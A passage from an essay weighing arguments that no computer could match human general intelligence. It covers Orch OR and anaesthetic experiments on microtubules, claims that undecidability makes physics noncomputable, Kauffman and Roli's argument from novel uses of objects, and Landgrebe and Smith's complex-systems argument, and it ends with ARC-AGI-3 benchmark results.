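These are calculations, and the laboratory evidence concerns much smaller effects. Researchers can shine ultraviolet light on microtubules in a test tube and track the absorbed energy as it passes between molecules of tryptophan, one of tubulin's building blocks. In an experiment that Ma and Wang discuss, the energy travelled about 6.6 nanometres, which is hard to explain if it only hops from one molecule to the next. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports that two anaesthetics,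 etomidate and isoflurane, shortened this distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres.

This suggests that microtubules have quantum properties at room temperature and that anaesthetics affect them. But the energy moved less than the length of one tubulin unit (about eight nanometres), whereas Orch OR needs billions of tubulins to act together. The 2026 review *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* finds no good evidence that microtubules can sustain long-lived superpositions at body temperature and no demonstration of quantum processing by microtubules in a living animal.

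### Anaesthetics and microtubules

Anaesthetic gases remove consciousness while much of the brain's other activity continues. If they do this by disturbing microtubules, a drug that stabilises microtubules might make them less effective. Khan and colleagues tested this in eight rats using the stabilising drug epothilone B. They put each rat in a chamber with the anaesthetic gas isoflurane, turned it on its back at intervals, and counted it as unconscious when it failed to get back on its feet within 30 seconds.

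After receiving the drug, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness, and seven of the eight had a longer average time. The researchers measuring this didn't know which rats had received the drug. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.0016).

The main weakness is that every rat had its sessions without the drug first. Rats can become tolerant to isoflurane, so some of the delay may have come from repeated exposure. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could explain at most about 40 of the 69 seconds. But they also tested four rats that never received the drug, and these rats' times increased by 69 seconds over about 70 days. After a break of 41 days, their times rose by a further 4.5 seconds per day, the same rate as in the treated rats after their injections. Tolerance may therefore explain more of the delay than they estimated.

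Ma and Wang report that Li and colleagues found broadly similar effects in mice in 2025 using other drugs that act on microtubules, which gives the finding some further support. However, isoflurane affects many parts of a cell. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice*, for example, presents evidence for a different target, a channel that releases calcium inside cells. The researchers bred mice with a version of the channel that isoflurane doesn't activate, to test whether the mice would resist the anaesthetic.

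Even if microtubules are an important target, quantum effects need not be involved. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that isoflurane could interfere with transport along microtubules, which might weaken the signals between neurons. They prefer the quantum explanation because Orch OR predicted that microtubules would matter, while other theories of consciousness make no prediction about them.

*A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (Wiest, 2025) also cites evidence from brain scans. In 2022, Christian Kerskens and David López-Pérez reported magnetic resonance signals that followed the heartbeat in people who were awake, and interpreted them as a sign of entanglement, a quantum connection between particles. Ma and Wang note that blood pulsing through the brain might produce such signals without entanglement, and that no independent group has published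 a replication.

### Quantum effects and noncomputable effects

Even if further experiments confirmed that microtubules hold large superpositions and that anaesthetics work by disrupting them, this wouldn't support the no-match premise, because standard quantum effects are computable. Ma and Wang mention evidence that quantum effects play a part in photosynthesis and in birds' sense of the earth's magnetic field, but this isn't taken as evidence that no program could simulate photosynthesis. Campero and colleagues list quantum properties and noncomputable abilities as separate objections to digital consciousness.

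An ordinary computer might be too slow to simulate a brain that made heavy use of superpositions. Engineers could then try a quantum computer, whose behavior is also computable.

Aaronson raises another possible limit, which is that quantum mechanics prevents anyone from making an exact copy of an unknown quantum state. If a person's mind depended on the precise quantum state of their brain, engineers might be unable to copy that mind into a machine or predict what the person would do next. But a machine could be generally intelligent without duplicating anyone, just as a new employee can do a job well without being a copy of their predecessor.

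To support the no-match premise, an experiment would have to show that microtubules do something useful that no feasible program could do. None of the experiments with anaesthetics, light or brain scans tested this.

### Does undecidability show that nature is noncomputable?

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, try to establish noncomputable physics without experiments on the brain. They consider a future theory of quantum gravity that would explain everything in nature, including space and time themselves. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

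1. Such a theory would be a consistent formal system that could express arithmetic.
2. By Gödel's theorem, some true statements in the theory's language would have no proof in the theory. A theorem of Alfred Tarski implies that the theory couldn't define truth for its own statements, and a theorem of Gregory Chaitin implies that it couldn't settle statements above a certain level of complexity.
3. Some of these unprovable truths would be physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.
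4. An algorithm therefore cannot produce all of physical reality. A complete theory would need a further "truth predicate", with axioms that no program could list, to certify the remaining facts.

Faizal and colleagues conclude that the universe can't be a computer simulation. They connect their argument to Orch OR, suggesting that collapses in the brain might let mathematicians recognise truths that computers can't.

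The fourth step is mistaken because proving facts about a process is different from carrying it out. Redden (2025) illustrates the difference in *Provability vs. Execution* with the Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells, each either live or dead. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live.

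No program can tell, for every starting pattern in Conway's Game of Life, whether the pattern will eventually settle down. But a laptop can easily run the game, because working out the next step only requires counting neighbours, not answering that undecidable question. The universe might likewise follow computable laws from one moment to the next, even though no theory could prove every truth about its future. To rule out a simulation, Faizal and colleagues would have to show that computing the universe's next state requires solving an undecidable problem.

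The third step is doubtful too. A critic quoted in the discussion *Universe can't be a simulation?* (Denkenberger, 2025) asks why we should expect to be able to build a physical counterpart of every undecidable statement. Faizal and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that physicists have already found undecidable physical properties. For example, no algorithm can determine for every possible material whether exciting it takes some minimum amount of energy. But that result concerns idealised materials of infinite size. For a finite piece described by standard quantum mechanics, a program can calculate the energies to any desired precision.

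The paper also relies on Lucas and Penrose's argument to show that people can grasp truths beyond formal proof, so it can't independently support that argument. The truth predicate doesn't fill the gap in Penrose's physics either. Faizal and colleagues suggest that it acts on quantum states through collapse, but they give no law that determines where the mirror would end up.

### What if Orch OR is true?

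If microtubules host noncomputable collapses, the effect on intelligence depends on what the collapses contribute. Suppose each collapse determines whether a neuron fires. If the outcome is random, a program with a source of random numbers can do as well, and if it follows a computable rule, a program can follow the same rule.

The collapses would therefore have to supply noncomputable information that helps with the problem at hand. When a mathematician wonders whether a certain program halts, her microtubules would have to enter a state that depends on that program, the collapse would have to favour the correct answer, and that answer would have to reach the neurons that control her speech. The formula for the collapse time depends only on how mass is arranged, and nobody has explained how such an arrangement could encode a question about a program or why gravity would make the collapse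 favour the correct answer.

Even a brain that could do this might use it only for rare mathematical questions, which wouldn't be enough to support the necessity premise.

If the necessity premise is also true, however, the argument would rule out general intelligence on ordinary computers, but not in every kind of machine. *Hypercomputation* distinguishes simulating a physical process from harnessing it to compute something, and some noncomputable processes may be impossible to harness. But if brains used one to solve problems, that would show that a physical system can harness it.

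Engineers could then try to build a device that does the same. They might use microtubules, which researchers already study outside living cells, or some other material, since Penrose's formula applies to any mass. An ordinary computer could do the computable steps and use the device for the noncomputable ones, much as some computers now get random numbers from a physical source. The combined machine wouldn't be computable hardware, so the argument wouldn't apply to it. If Orch OR is also right that each orchestrated collapse is a moment of experience, the machine might have qualia.

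## Does coping with new situations require more than computation?

Kauffman and Roli (2023) argue in *What is consciousness?* that no ordinary computer could be generally intelligent, because none could improvise new uses for objects as people do. For example, someone with nothing made for stopping a ceiling leak might wrap a cork in a wax-soaked rag, push it into the hole and hold it there with duct tape. Kauffman and Roli think people can do this because conscious experience lets them see what things could be used for. Few published arguments link qualia to the limits of machines so directly, and this one doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem or on what words mean.

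### The uses of an engine block

Kauffman and Roli call a possible use of a thing an "affordance", a term from the psychologist James Gibson. A flat surface affords sitting, for example. An engine block holds an engine's cylinders, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor or as a paperweight, and its corners can crack open coconuts. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The uses of an object have no definite number and no order, so nobody can list them. Nor can anyone deduce one use from another. The fact that an engine block holds down paper doesn't imply that it cracks coconuts.
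2. A program can only deduce things from the properties and rules it already contains, so it can't find a use that doesn't follow from them.
3. General intelligence requires finding new uses, because it includes common sense and dealing with ill-defined situations. A computer without a body therefore can't be generally intelligent.
4. A robot can try things out, but its early steps give no sign of whether it is getting closer to success. It has to rely on luck, which takes far too long.
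5. People find new uses easily, so they are not computers. No system that obeys classical physics could do it either, so the mind must be partly quantum.
6. The mind becomes entangled with its surroundings and collapses the combined quantum state. It experiences the result as qualia, which let it perceive the relevant uses together.

Kauffman and Roli first conclude that computers can't be generally intelligent. They bring in qualia only in the last step, to explain why people don't share this supposed limit. So they don't infer the limit from noncomputable qualia.

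Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that the limit doesn't depend on qualia. They base it on organisms' ability to maintain and repair themselves, which gives them needs and therefore goals of their own. They say that even bacteria choose between actions in this sense, and that such choices don't require consciousness. But a capable person can also work well toward goals that someone else has set, as most employees do.

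### Can a program list what a robot could do?

A robot arm that can receive any of 1,000 commands every tenth of a second has 1,000⁶⁰⁰, or 10¹⁸⁰⁰, possible sequences of commands for one minute. A short program could generate these one after another, including every use of a screwdriver the arm could carry out in that minute, even uses nobody has thought of. The program would never finish in practice, and nearly all the sequences would be useless. The useful ones are therefore hard to find, but a program can still represent them.

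Kauffman and Roli go further and claim that set theory, and with it all of mathematics, doesn't apply to uses, because, they argue, we can't prove whether the uses of a screwdriver are the same as the uses of an engine block. But two sets can be the same, or different, without anyone being able to prove it. For example, nobody knows whether the set of counterexamples to Goldbach's conjecture is empty, yet mathematicians can still reason about that set.

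### Finding what nobody could deduce

Every step a program takes follows from its instructions and its input, but the input can contain new facts. Suppose a robot hits coconuts against a cushion, a plank and the corner of an engine block, and records what happens. It learns that the corner cracks them, which it could not have deduced from the block's use as a paperweight.

Kauffman and Roli reply that learning from examples only covers features the program has already identified. This fairly describes programs that rely on a hand-written list of objects and properties. But neural networks form features that no programmer listed, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Kauffman and Roli also accept that a program could work out how to crack a coconut on an engine block if it knew that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting breakable things against such corners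 breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable. A program could learn the general rule from rocks and kerbs, then apply it to the first engine block it encounters, as a person might well do.

Search can also find things that no one put into a program. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes changes to programs and an automatic evaluator scores the results. On 67 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution for most and improved on it for several. The paper attributes this novelty to the search and the evaluator together, rather than to the language model alone.

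Programs have found new uses for objects in a similar way. In 2019, OpenAI described simulated agents that played hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it over the walls of the hiders' shelter, which the researchers hadn't known was possible in their simulation.

Kauffman and Roli compare a program's possibilities to Lego bricks, which fit together only in ways their makers have fixed, and a simulation is arguably limited in the same way. But Jon Bird and Paul Layzell's *The Evolved Radio* (2002) describes a search that used a real circuit board. A program repeatedly changed the connections between transistors and kept the versions that came closest to producing a regular, oscillating signal. Although the program contained no information about radios, one circuit produced its signal by picking up radio waves from nearby computers, with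 the board's wiring acting as an aerial.

### How slow is trial and error?

Unlike these searches, Kauffman and Roli's robot has no score to guide it. To crack a coconut, it might have to turn the engine block by 40 degrees, which brings no reward by itself, then tilt the block, pick up the coconut and swing it at a corner with the right force.

Suppose a task has five steps, with ten options at each, and only one sequence works. A robot that gets no feedback until the end may have to try all 100,000 sequences. At a minute each, this would take about ten weeks. If it could tell after each step whether it had chosen correctly, it would have to try at most 50 options.

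Kauffman and Roli's objection to robots is therefore that they will *rarely* find a series of new uses in the time available, which is weaker than saying that they can't. The estimate also assumes a blind search for each new task, though Kauffman and Roli point out that there are indefinitely many ways to crack a coconut on an engine block, any of which would do.

A robot can also do most of its searching in advance. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Antoine Cully and colleagues (2015) used a computer simulation of a six-legged robot to build a collection of about 13,000 ways of walking. When they damaged the real robot, it used the collection to choose which ways to try and usually found one that worked within two minutes, without a diagnosis of the damage. Learning to limp is easier than mending a ceiling, but the experiment shows how earlier experience can shorten a search that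 would otherwise be hopeless.

People also take a long time to find some uses. Kauffman and Roli describe human technology growing from about ten kinds of stone tool 2.6 million years ago to billions of products now. For more than a million years of that time, people and their ancestors made hand axes to much the same basic design. This would be surprising if experience simply showed people what things could be used for, but less so if they also depend on trial and error and on copying one another.

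### What is experience supposed to add?

Kauffman and Roli accept that evolution would find new uses for things even if no organism had any experience. For example, lungs became swim bladders in some fish through mutation and natural selection. "It works but it is slow," they write. So on their account, finding new uses doesn't require qualia, and experience only makes it faster.

That would support the causal premise, but it wouldn't establish the no-match premise. For that, Kauffman and Roli would have to show that no feasible program could search as efficiently as a person does, and they compare people only with programs that search blindly. They ask how we could tell that a series of steps would succeed if we didn't experience its parts together. A chess program does something like this without any obvious need for experience when it judges a series of moves before making the first.

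Kauffman and Roli argue that no classical system could see new uses, because possibilities follow a different logic from facts. Before a coin toss, heads and tails are both possible, but the coin can't land both ways. Classical systems are always in one definite state, so Kauffman and Roli conclude that they can't model possibilities. But a weather program on an ordinary laptop can calculate a definite number for each possibility, such as a 40 per cent chance of rain and a 60 per cent chance that it stays dry. Kauffman and Roli themselves say that their claim "must survive severe critique".

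They cite experiments on telepathy, precognition and attempts to influence quantum devices by thought as evidence that the mind is quantum. Most scientists don't find these experiments convincing. Even if minds do collapse quantum states, it is unclear why a collapse would reveal a useful way to use a cork rather than a useless way.

In a thesis on qualitative states (roughly, qualia), Kyambadde makes a more modest claim. People use these states to form knowledge and to solve new problems independently, Kyambadde argues, and a machine with general intelligence like ours would need to replicate the independence they make possible. This leaves open whether a program could replicate that independence without qualitative states.

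### Changing the space of possibilities

In a later article in *Artificial intelligence*, Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026) distinguish two kinds of novelty. Something is unpredictable if we can't tell which of the known possibilities will occur, and "unprestatable" if we can't even state the possibilities in advance. They argue that current AI systems are to some extent unpredictable but never unprestatable, whereas evolution and human art can be both.

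A language model can only produce sequences from a fixed set of symbols, so its space of possible outputs is fixed. The same is true of a novelist with a typewriter, and *Middlemarch* is no less original for being one of the finitely many texts of its length. If the space of possibilities instead means the ideas that people have had so far, a program can change it too, by writing down an idea that nobody has had.

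*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) agrees that systems based on language models fall short of transformational creativity, which changes the rules of a field, as a composer does by giving up musical keys rather than writing another waltz. The paper says that these systems already produce valuable, novel and surprising results, though the most creative results depend on careful prompting. An agent that writes its own new tools could in principle transform a field, but the paper says that agents built on present language models are unlikely to do so.

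This claim is about how current systems work, and it doesn't rule out a program that could be creative in this way. Most capable people never transform a field either, so general intelligence doesn't seem to require this kind of creativity.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that mind, body and environment interact in ways too complex for any computer to model. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs their argument like this:

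1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software, which requires a mathematical model that can predict its behaviour.
3. No mathematical model can predict a complex system in this way.
4. Human-level machine intelligence is therefore impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith say that the usual methods fail for complex systems because averages over space and time lose essential information, and because the systems' behaviour depends on more than the last step or two. A joke in a conversation, for example, may depend on a remark from an hour earlier. They add that an approximate model's results will deviate exponentially from reality. An error of one part in a billion that doubled every second would grow as large as the whole quantity in about 30 seconds.

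Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof of impossibility like the one for the halting problem. They show at most that no *known* kind of mathematics can model the brain. To rule out new kinds, they appeal to the opinions of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport also points out that the textbook from which they take their account of complex systems, by Stefan Thurner and colleagues, describes such systems as "algorithmic".

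He also denies that AI needs a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith say that self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof, but human drivers don't have it. A car that caused fewer serious accidents than people do would be good enough. Rapaport adds that any useful model has to leave things out. A balloonist who tried to track every atom of gas would be less able to fly the balloon.

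His reply is most convincing when we separate predicting a person from performing as well as one. Landgrebe and Smith may be right that no program could predict what a particular woman will say an hour into a conversation, but her brother couldn't either, and he might be just as good at conversation. A simulation of her may still say sensible things even if small errors make it drift away from what she would have said. Drift alone therefore doesn't support the no-match premise.

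*Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* finds a related ambiguity in the argument. Emulating a brain could mean reproducing one particular brain or producing something of the same general type. The paper argues that each meaning makes one of the premises false.

Landgrebe and Smith's view does lead to a prediction about performance. They regard mastery of language as necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, and they wrote that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. Rapaport thought in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, though he denied that it understood what it was saying. Landgrebe and Smith replied to critics that ChatGPT had changed nothing. Chatbots still give some inappropriate answers, but so do people, so Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why a program must do so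 more often.

### Mikki's noncomputable machines

Said Mikki thinks ordinary computers can't reach general intelligence but other machines might. *Artificial General Intelligence, Noncomputability, and Dynamical Systems* starts from Penrose's argument and proposes that general intelligence is noncomputable by nature. Mikki suggests building it from networks of interacting agents that use noncomputable physics or have a structure that is in some way infinite, possibly with the help of quantum probability and nonlocal connections.

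His mathematics for such networks describes random processes whose next step can depend on their whole history. That dependence alone doesn't make a process noncomputable, since a program can store the history and consult it. The noncomputability has to come from the physics or the infinite structure, and no one has built a device that uses either to compute a noncomputable function. He relies on Penrose's argument to conclude that intelligence needs such a device, so his proposal has the same problems as that argument.

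Kauffman and Roli also suggest that researchers could already build new kinds of machine, called "trans-Turing systems", from proteins and other soft materials that move between quantum and classical behaviour. So neither proposal rules out artificial general intelligence altogether.

### Tests that require new solutions

If computers can't cope with novelty, they should fail tests designed to be unlike anything they have encountered before. One such test is ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It puts a system into a series of simple games without explaining the rules or the goal, so the system has to work out by playing what its actions do and how to win. People can solve all the games. When the test came out, the best AI model scored about 0.5 per cent. Kauffman and Roli could have cited that result in their favour.

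Six months later, Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and the Standard one is the same for every company's models. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's working context.

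The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the figure to compare with other models' scores. The higher figure also matters for the argument about computability, because the model and its harness are both software running on computable hardware, and together they solved almost everything in a test built around unfamiliar problems. Part of that success may have come from engineers who knew what kind of test the system would face, though they didn't have to know the solution to each game.

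ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is an artificial general intelligence. The games take place on a screen and allow only a few kinds of action, so a high score doesn't show that a system could repair a ceiling with a cork and a rag. The repair also involves judging how wet plaster will behave, and a mistake may bring the ceiling down.
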